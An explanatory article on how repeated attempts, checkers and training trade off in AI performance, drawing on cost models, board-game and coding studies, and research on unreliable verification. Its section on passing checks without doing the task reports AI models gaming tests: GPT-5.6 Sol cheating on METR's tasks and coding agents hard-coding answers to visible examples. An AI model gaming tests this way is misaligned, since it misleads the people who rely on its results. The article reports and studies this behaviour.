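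They also prove, under mild conditions, that coverage follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of tasks near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. When *b* is small, many tasks have *p* very close to zero, and coverage rises slowly. In tests on artificial data, estimating this distribution first let them predict the exponent with 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the coverage curve directly.

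A company's list of bugs may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the pattern is common partly because benchmark designers choose problems of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking curves.

A pure power law also implies that coverage approaches 100%, which is impossible if some tasks are blind spots. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) therefore multiplies a similar formula by a ceiling that can be below 100%. The ceiling is hard to measure because very hard tasks look like blind spots.

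Knowing how the chance of success varies between tasks can still help a company decide when to stop. Suppose the model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, which are its blind spots. Ten failures in a row then raise the chance that a task is a blind spot from 50% to 90%, and twenty raise it to 99%. By then the company would do better to try another model or ask a programmer. If the chances vary continuously, the company has no such clear stopping point and has to decide whether the next success is worth the cost.

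### What a success costs

Because an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and somebody pays for each attempt and each check, the expected cost of a success is

(attempt cost + checking cost) / *p*

Suppose a weak model costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while a strong one costs $0.30 and succeeds 60% of the time. If checks are free, a success costs $0.20 on average with the weak model and $0.50 with the strong one. If each check costs $0.10, the weak model's cost rises to $1.20 and the strong model's only to $0.67, because the weak model needs six times as many checks per success.

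The two models cost the same per success when checking an attempt costs 3.6 cents. An automatic test may well cost less than that, but a person paid $60 an hour costs a dollar for each minute spent checking. If each check takes a minute, a success costs $10.20 with the weak model and $2.17 with the strong one. Cheap models are therefore most attractive when nobody has to check the failed attempts by hand.

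The calculation also depends on the task. The weak model's 10% success rate may be an average that includes tasks it can't solve in any number of attempts. A company can try the weak model first and pass the tasks it fails to the stronger model, but it then pays for both models on the hardest tasks.

### When more attempts help

Even when each attempt has a real chance of success and the results are easy to check, a hundred attempts may help much less than the formula predicts. A model that misunderstands a bug may write nearly the same wrong patch each time. Levi therefore counts the *i*th attempt as 1/*i*<sup>*κ*</sup> of an independent one, where a larger *κ* means that later attempts count for less (this *κ* is unrelated to the one in the Weibull curve). With *κ* = 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is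 then 17% instead of 63%.

Levi found that this formula matched measured coverage well for large numbers of attempts, but so did a formula in which attempts are independent and tasks differ in difficulty. A coverage curve alone therefore doesn't show what is slowing progress. A different prompt or a second model may help a great deal if the attempts are too similar, but rewording the prompt will do little if the remaining tasks are very hard for the model.

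Failures must also be easy to undo. The weak model in the cost example fails nine times for each success on average, while the strong one fails less than once. If repairing each failure costs a dollar and checks are free, a success costs $9.20 with the weak model and $1.17 with the strong one. Some failures also end the search. If a lock jams after three wrong tries, an agent with a 10% chance per try opens it 27% of the time, and one with a 60% chance opens it 94% of the time.

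Finally, there has to be enough time. A company with enough computers can run 299 fresh attempts at once in little more time than one takes, but it can't run steps in parallel when each depends on the last. MAKER could collect the votes for a move in parallel, but at one second per move, a million moves in a row would take about twelve days. Attempts outside a computer can be even slower. Nobody can run 299 two-year drug trials one after another, and running them all at once would require 299 groups of patients.

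## How many attempts a stronger model is worth

Since 2021, several research groups have measured how much search or how many attempts a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. In some cases, a model with a tenth of the training compute can match the stronger model by using about fifteen times as much compute at test time. In others, no practical number of attempts is enough. The result depends mostly on the task and on who or what checks the attempts.

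### The trade in a board game

One of the cleanest measurements comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns a game by playing itself. An AlphaZero player uses a network to judge positions and suggest moves, and searches through possible continuations. Jones could therefore strengthen a player by using more compute to train its network or by letting it search more positions before each move.

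On a nine-by-nine board, a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. For example, a player that had to search 150 positions per move could get the same results by searching ten if a network of the same size was trained for ten times as much compute. A player must search at least one position per move, so more training can't reduce the search below that. The search had to rely on the network's own evaluation of each position, because there was no external check during play.

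Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up. He also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number for every unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones accepts that this may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, training may simply give a Hex player more strategies to draw from.

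In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated the Hex experiment and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on the level of play. For weak players, about forty times as much search reduced the training needed by a factor of ten, while for strong players, about thirteen times as much search reduced it by a factor of forty. Perfect play required a certain amount of both, so one could no longer be traded for the other.

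They also analysed AlphaCode, an early DeepMind system for programming contests. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, using about 28 times as much test-time compute cut the training compute needed by a factor of ten. If every program could go through the tests, they estimated that a million times as much test-time compute would cut it by a factor of a thousand. They have little confidence in this estimate, because it extends the curve well beyond the data and results on some mathematics problems levelled off.

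Even when it takes a million attempts to match a thousandfold increase in training compute, the attempts can use less compute on a single problem. By their figures, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about as much computation as producing a trillion tokens with it. A million attempts of 1,000 tokens each therefore use only a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, whereas the stronger model would need a thousand times that training compute. A laboratory with one important problem should use repeated attempts, while a company that answers millions of questions a day would do better to train the stronger model.

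### Small models with many attempts

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, measured the trade-off between more attempts and a stronger model on 500 problems from school mathematics competitions, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained one copy of the model to revise its own answers and another to judge each step of a solution. The system used the second copy to choose an answer without seeing the answer key.

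Revisions worked best on easy problems, where the first answer tends to be on the right track. Hard problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. With the mixture adjusted to the difficulty of the problem, 64 attempts did as well as 256 fresh starts. But revising also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among the successive versions instead of taking the last.

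Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Both had to use the same total computation for training and use. The small model's training was cheaper, and it could spend the savings on attempts, but these savings had to last for every question that users would ever ask. If *M* is how many times larger the big model is, and *R* is the number of tokens it will produce in use divided by the number of tokens in its training data, the small model can multiply its test-time compute by

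*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

The 3 is there because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. With *M* = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal test-time compute if *R* is 0.16, but only about 16 times if *R* is 22.

When users would ask few questions, the small model generally beat the large one on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on harder ones. On the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved in a single attempt, extra attempts helped very little and the larger model did better. The larger model also tended to do better when users would ask many questions. Snell and colleagues conclude that pretraining compute and inference compute cannot be exchanged one for one.

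Even this result somewhat favors the small model. The researchers used 2,048 attempts per problem to measure difficulty but didn't count the compute this took, and they gave the large model no extra attempts. They also made the large model bigger without giving it more training data, which isn't the most efficient use of training compute.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method, running models up to 10,000 times on the same problem and starting afresh each time. Tests checked the programs, and Lean checked the formal proofs. For ordinary mathematics problems, the researchers compared the final answers with the answer key, so those results measure how often at least one attempt was correct, but not whether the correct answer could be picked out without the key. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems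 with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

They also tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs and other issues from real software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, resolved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% in one. DeepSeek needed far fewer attempts to beat stronger models that used the same agent software, as the following table shows. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of issues resolved.

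| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues resolved | Total cost | Cost per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

The models and prices are from 2024, but the table is still a good example of when repeated attempts are worthwhile. The weaker model cost about a twentieth as much per attempt, it could already resolve some of the issues, and tests were available to check its work.

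The best model varied by task, however. For the same test-time compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on formal proofs and two sets of mathematics problems. On programming contests, the larger model almost always did better.

Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. The curves for models from the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways, which on this scale means multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. Suppose a small model needs 20 attempts to reach the coverage that a larger model from its family reaches in 2. If the curves have exactly the same shape, the small model will need 200 attempts to match 20 by the larger one. Within one family and on one task, a weaker model therefore needs a fairly constant multiple of a stronger model's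 attempts to match its coverage.

Later work has made up for much bigger differences in size. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on school-competition problems if it uses test-time compute well. The best way to use that compute depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem, so somebody has to find the right method for each case.

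### One generation at the programming olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two generations of much stronger models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Contestants wrote programs for six problems and could submit up to 50 attempts per problem to the official tests. A gold medal required about 360 of the 600 possible points.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra reinforcement learning on programming. Engineers also designed a special procedure for it:

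1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and the system ran all the programs on them.
3. The system put programs with identical outputs into one group, because they were probably right or wrong together.
4. It ranked the groups, using a learned score and the results of the public tests, and submitted the best programs first.

OpenAI later tried the same problems with o3, a general model trained with more reinforcement learning. It wrote only 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

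| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, programs chosen by the special procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

Even with 200 times as many submissions, o1-ioi scored over 30 points less than o3, so one model generation was worth more than a 200-fold increase in submissions. But o1-ioi had already written thousands of programs when it could submit only 50, and it gained 149 points when it could submit 10,000 per problem to the official tests. So it was behind o3 mainly because it couldn't tell which of its programs were right. Measured by programs written instead, the new generation was worth at least a tenfold increase.

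Neither factor accounts for how much computation went into each attempt. Part of o3's advantage came from doing some of the trial and error within a single attempt. On problems where checking was difficult, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the outputs of the two. OpenAI's engineers had designed a checking procedure for o1-ioi, but o3 learnt a version of it through reinforcement learning, so it needed less help from the software around it.

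Large numbers of attempts have remained useful at this contest. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They also generated many programs and grouped them by behaviour before choosing which to submit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold-medal score of 439 on the same problems with up to 2,000 generations, and 508 with up to 5,000. Its system worked in rounds, so later programs could build on the results of earlier ones.

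### Training a model for many attempts

A developer who knows that users will run a model many times on each problem can take this into account during training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how, starting from the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. The rule is to use about 20 tokens of text for each adjustable number in the model, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training.

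Roberts and colleagues extend the formula behind the rule to

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> + *G*/*k*<sup>*γ*</sup>

*L* is an average of −log(coverage), so lower is better. *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* the number of training tokens and *k* the number of attempts per problem. The researchers estimate the values of the other letters from experiments. *E* is the part of *L* that increasing *N*, *D* or *k* cannot remove, and each of the other terms shrinks as one of those three grows.

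The developer has one budget for training, which takes about 6*ND* calculations, and another for running the model, where *k* attempts take about 2*Nk* calculations per token of output. If the model is half the size, the developer can train it on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts for the same money. This raises the second term of the formula but lowers the third and fourth. The best model is the one with the lowest sum.

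In practice the ideal model was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends. In one comparison, two models had the same two budgets. The larger had 455 million adjustable numbers, with about 20 training tokens for each, and could make about two attempts per problem. The smaller had 37 million, with about 3,100 training tokens for each, and could make 27 attempts. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the larger model's coverage was 27% and the smaller one's was 50%. The best small models with extra training text also had higher coverage on the other seven tasks. Further training on three of these tasks brought the ideal model slightly closer to the Chinchilla rule but didn't reverse the result.

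Both models in the comparison took the same training compute, so repeated attempts made up for the small model's size, not for less training. Developers had already trained small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models use less compute per answer. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for example, had about 290 training tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues give developers a reason to train small models on even more text if users will rely on repeated attempts.

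It is uncertain whether this applies to large models. All the models in the experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to make recommendations for bigger ones. Some of the wins also mean very little. On one set of school science questions, the best small model won by 0.14% to 0.07%. The results measure only coverage, so the recommendations suit coding agents with good tests better than chatbots without a checker.

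### Where the exchange breaks down

Each extra attempt usually helps less than the one before. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates school-level word problems with any number of arithmetic operations, and their answers. They measured how accuracy falls as the number of operations grows, and combined the results into one score. With two small models, multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor added about the same number of points each time. For example, if going from 1 to 10 attempts adds 50 points, going from 10 to 100 adds another 50, and so does going from 100 to 1,000.

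The improvement was mostly on short problems and gradually disappeared as problems got longer. Stronger models could handle much longer problems in a single attempt. On the hardest type, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell below 50% accuracy at 7 operations, the 72-billion-parameter version at 21, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, at 100. A company whose problems have five operations might well choose the small model and run it repeatedly, but it would need a better model for problems with fifty.

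More recent measurements of longer reasoning fit this pattern, though not always as neatly. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. The best result for a given type of model kept rising with more compute, but no single method of using that compute was best everywhere.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares models on difficult science questions. The weaker model needed 1.6 million tokens to match a model with ten times as much training compute, which needed 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to Jones's figure for Hex, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio on other tasks. MIRI also warns that extra tokens can replace training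 compute only up to a point.

A weaker model can have blind spots, where no number of attempts will match a stronger model. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on programming contests, and none solved any problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. But with the same number of attempts, one of the smallest got the right answer at least once on 57% of competition mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Lucky guesses may also explain part of the gap, since a model can guess a mathematics answer but will hardly ever write a working program by luck.

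Missing knowledge is a similar obstacle. Villalobos and Atkinson don't expect the usual trade to work for tasks that require specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A model that has never seen the name of a village's mayor can list a thousand plausible names but can't tell which is right, so looking the name up would help far more than another thousand attempts.

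### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

More training may remove a blind spot, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do this. Some think it gives a model new abilities, while others think it mostly reduces the number of attempts the model needs to find solutions it could already reach. If the second group is right, a developer spends money on reinforcement learning up front so that users need fewer attempts later.

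The main evidence for this second view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning, using known answers or tests to check their output. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose, the base models (those without this training) caught up and then overtook them. In mathematics, this usually took tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version in 128 attempts.

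A model given many attempts might just guess the final answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems the models had solved. Among those from a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one correct derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For those from a harder competition, the figures were five of six and four of six. The samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the base models' success.

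Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely but can make rare ones disappear. Compared with its base model, the trained model solves more problems with one attempt but fewer with many. By contrast, models that learnt from a stronger model's solutions often solved problems that their own base models could not.

Ordinary reinforcement learning might also fail to fix blind spots because it has nothing to strengthen when every attempt at a problem fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this explanation but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its original limits.

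Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning did extend what a model could do. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested models on spatial puzzles in images. On some puzzles, the base models found almost no valid solutions however many attempts they had, but the trained models succeeded, and their skills carried over to other tasks with maps. The paper suggests that on language tasks the gain may be more in efficiency, so both sides could be right about different tasks.

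Both could also be right about different stages of training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that coverage can first shrink, as training concentrates on solutions the model already finds, and later expand. It cites work in which prolonged training led models to solutions outside their original range.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Reinforcement learning can improve the simple steps a model already gets right sometimes, and these steps may combine into solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in ten million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will solve the problem in about 35% of its attempts.

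The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain the right reasoning. They based their conclusions on practical numbers, such as 128 and 1,024. If only a practical number of attempts is allowed, the model in the ten-step example has gained a new ability. But the example does not show that reinforcement learning can teach a step the model has never got right. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), there is evidence that models learn to combine skills from their earlier training, but it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

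OpenAI's olympiad results suggest that a lot of reinforcement learning can achieve more than one would expect from the smaller experiments by Yue and colleagues. With 50 submissions, o3 beat o1-ioi with 10,000, and OpenAI credits the improvement mainly to further reinforcement learning. But o3 also had newer training data, and o1-ioi might have matched it if given 100,000 submissions. Either way, the trained model is the better choice for someone who can make only a few attempts. The base model is worth considering only for someone who can make hundreds of attempts per problem and has a reliable way to check them.

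## What happens when success cannot be checked reliably

Few people have a perfectly reliable way to check hundreds of attempts. A formal proof checker comes close, but test suites, language-model judges and human reviewers are all fallible, and some work has no checker at all. Without a perfectly reliable check, more attempts improve results only up to a limit.

### How wrong answers get through

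Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also passes a share *f* of the wrong ones. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, the first answer to pass is right with a chance of

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* = 5%, 95% of the accepted answers are right for a model that is right half the time, but only 17% are right for a model that is right 1% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the weaker model produces about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 100 right answers and about 495 of the wrong ones. Another 10,000 attempts add more accepted answers of both kinds in the same proportion.

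According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), when the number of attempts is limited, the chance of ending up with a right answer is the chance that any answer passes the checker multiplied by the share of passing answers that are right. A mediocre checker lowers success only slightly in a short search, but much more in a long one. With ten attempts, the weaker model succeeds 7.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% with a perfect checker. With a hundred attempts, it succeeds 17% of the time, compared with 63%.

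For 95% of the weaker model's passing answers to be right, the checker could pass only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Three independent checks with *f* = 5% would be more than enough, but checks are seldom independent. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted about half of them. If their mistakes had been independent, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were.

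Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using a single call barely helped on these problems. The vote accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

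### Why a weak model may never catch up

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first systematic account of how unreliable checking affects weak models. Models of varying strength wrote short programs for a set of exercises called HumanEval. The exercises' ordinary tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs really worked. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned fractions into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

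The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its programs that were wrong among those that passed the tests. For some models, a program that passed was less likely to be right than GPT-4o's untested first attempt. With these tests, such a model can't match GPT-4o by trying again, even with unlimited computation.

Iyengar's later figures complicate the simple formula because *f* differs between models. On the same exercises, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. This difference narrows the gap between weak and strong models in the share of passing programs that are right, but may not close it. At these rates, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be right, and 97% of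 the strong one's.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm that wrong programs do. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, a program that passes the tests is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The exercises left after a few attempts were mostly hard, and programs that passed on these were more likely to be wrong. When bugs did less harm, some models could usefully make many more attempts.

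The exercises were short and the models were old, and much of the effect came from a minority of exercises with poor tests. Better tests would raise the limit considerably. But the ordinary tests were at least written by people who knew what the programs should do, whereas a company that relies on an agent will often have to let a model write the tests as well as the code.

Checkers also reject right answers. This matters less in a long search, since the model can produce another right answer, but in a short search it can make checking worse than not checking. Iyengar reports that an agent repairing real software resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt at each. When the system discarded patches that a language model rated unlikely to work, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the system had no second patch to use instead.

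### Choosing among the attempts

A system can also compare its attempts and submit the best. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the benefit of repeated attempts remains when the system must choose without seeing the final test. They distinguish coverage from identifiability, which means having evidence that separates useful attempts from useless ones.

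Suppose one of 100 identical switches sets off an alarm. A program that picks switches at random will nearly always pick a harmless one, so its coverage is high. But it can't learn which switch to avoid by making more picks. It needs another source of information, such as a wiring diagram.

Weak evidence can be enough, however, if a system can collect a lot of it. A language model might compare a right patch with a wrong one and prefer the right one with probability ½ + *σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, a single comparison is right 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent comparisons is right about 98% of the time. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with 1/*σ*<sup>2</sup>, so with *σ* = 0.04 it takes about 650 to reach 98%.

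Sunkaraneni and colleagues build this into a procedure with three stages:

1. A model proposes *k* candidates.
2. Critics judge each candidate *m* times, and the system drops any candidate that a critic rejects.
3. A comparator votes *r* times on each remaining pair, and the system chooses the candidate that wins the most pairings.

Assume that critics never reject a useful candidate and that each critic call rejects a useless one with a chance of at least *β*. If there is a useful candidate among the *k*, the chance of choosing wrongly is at most

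*k*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *β*)<sup>*m*</sup>*e*<sup>−2*rσ*<sup>2</sup></sup>

With eight candidates, five critic calls that each catch 30% of the useless ones, and 401 votes per pair at *σ* = 0.1, the chance of a wrong choice is about 0.35%. A series of twenty such choices would therefore include an error at most 7% of the time. But each choice could take more than 11,000 comparisons, and the calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which was not true of Iyengar's judges. Repetition can also make a comparator that is usually wrong even less accurate. If it is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 votes is right about 16% of the time.

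In practice, the procedure needed far fewer votes. The main experiment used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and eight attempts included a correct patch for 79.0%. By choosing among the eight, the system solved 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. With only one vote per pair, it solved 75.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on adding up hundreds of weak preferences.

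The table shows how much the result varies. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that the system achieved.

| Task and model | One attempt | System's choice | At least one correct candidate | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Software repair, Qwen3.6-27B, comparator without the repository | about 63% | 67.0% | 79.2% | 24% |
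| Software repair, Qwen3.6-27B, comparator with the repository | about 63% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 40% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| Hard formal proofs | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

The two Qwen rows come from the most informative experiment. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the same set of patches and changed only the information available to the comparator. When it had access to the rest of the project's code (the repository), *σ* rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks the system solved rose by 2.6 percentage points. The gain on formal proofs is less certain, since chance could explain it.

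In other tests, a simple rule did better than a weak judge, and a comparator with the wrong preferences made the result worse than no selection. Scoring candidates one at a time also became less useful as their number grew, while pairwise comparison continued to work. On one set of school word problems, several candidates tied for the top score 93% of the time, so the critics' scores could not identify the best one.

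In 89% of the tasks that the GPT-5.4 nano system failed, none of the eight candidate patches was correct, so better judging could not have helped. Generating sixteen candidates raised the share of tasks with at least one correct patch only to 79.2%. Choosing was therefore no longer the main problem for this system, which needs a better source of patches.

### Passing the check without doing the task

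An agent told to work on a program until its tests pass can fix the program or find a way around the tests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of an honest solution and a 2% chance of an undetected cheat, two thirds of the apparent successes will be false. On a harder task, honest solutions become rarer, while cheating may stay just as easy.

In June 2026, cheating made it almost impossible to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

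METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. Another weakness is that only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR nevertheless doubts that Sol is far ahead of other leading models. The lowest estimate is the most useful for someone who wants the work done as requested, but it may understate what Sol could do without cheating.

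A system can also fit its work to the check without breaking any rules if the check covers only part of the task. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written descriptions of what a customer might want, such as an agent that translates scientific PDFs. In the tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent also received two example cases and could submit its work repeatedly to see how it scored on them. The researchers then froze the finished program and ran it on six new cases that tested other parts of the same description.

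Eleven of the 50 programs built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 at the end of development, but those eleven averaged only 9.9 on the new cases. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a 2,073-line database program, written by Qwen3.6, that recognised phrases from its two examples and answered with queries prepared for them. It scored 96 on the examples and failed all six new cases.

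In another group of tasks, the coding agents had to improve a working agent. Their changes added 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its program look for keywords and follow ready-made instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. This raised the score on the visible cases by 59.4 points and lowered the score on the hidden cases by 15.1.

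Some of these failures had causes other than fitting the examples too closely. More than half of the recorded hidden runs of programs built from scratch failed basic checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. A language model also graded most of the results, and repeated builds by the same agent could differ a lot. Still, the written description covered what the hidden cases tested. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro extended an existing program, the feedback named a requirement that the finished program then violated.

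The obvious remedies helped only partly. On two tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised scores by about 30 points, but adding two more didn't raise them further. An instruction to write extra tests raised the average on one task from 39 to 49, which is within the normal variation between runs, and barely changed the average on the other. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten programs with two and a half times as much running time per case, the average score was still 70 on the visible cases and 32 on the hidden ones.

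### Work without a reliable score

Some tasks have neither tests nor examples, so the system has to judge whether a revision is an improvement. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes an experiment by the startup TryAI in which four models copied two famous paintings with simulated pencils. The models could look at the canvas and compare it with the original any number of times.

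In all eight runs, the finished drawing was less similar to the painting than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, but the closest match came at about the fifth review. This was a small, informal test, and structural similarity is a crude measure of a drawing's quality. Saving the highest-scoring version, as autoresearch does, would have preserved the closest match. But this requires a reliable score, and TryAI had none for the five other drawings, which the models made from written descriptions.

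Research is a more important case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

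Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for experiments. It could search the web, start helper agents and get reviews from other AI tools.

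The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, who found them reasonable. But the authors rejected both finished papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that went well beyond the evidence and writing that was hard to follow.

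More persistence might have helped, since each agent left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. But both agents persisted with decisions they had made too early. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches within 14 hours, rejected them all on weak evidence and spent the remaining days defending the claim that nothing would work. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither tried a fundamentally different approach.

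The researchers also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and an agent loop. Whenever Sol stopped early, another model reviewed the paper and the loop sent Sol back to work. Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and used real-world data that Opus had neglected, but it still tested its ideas too weakly and made no new contribution. An agent loop can keep an agent from stopping too soon, but this one didn't make Sol change direction.

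The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as they acknowledge. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail at research, but its detailed logs are good evidence of how these agents failed.

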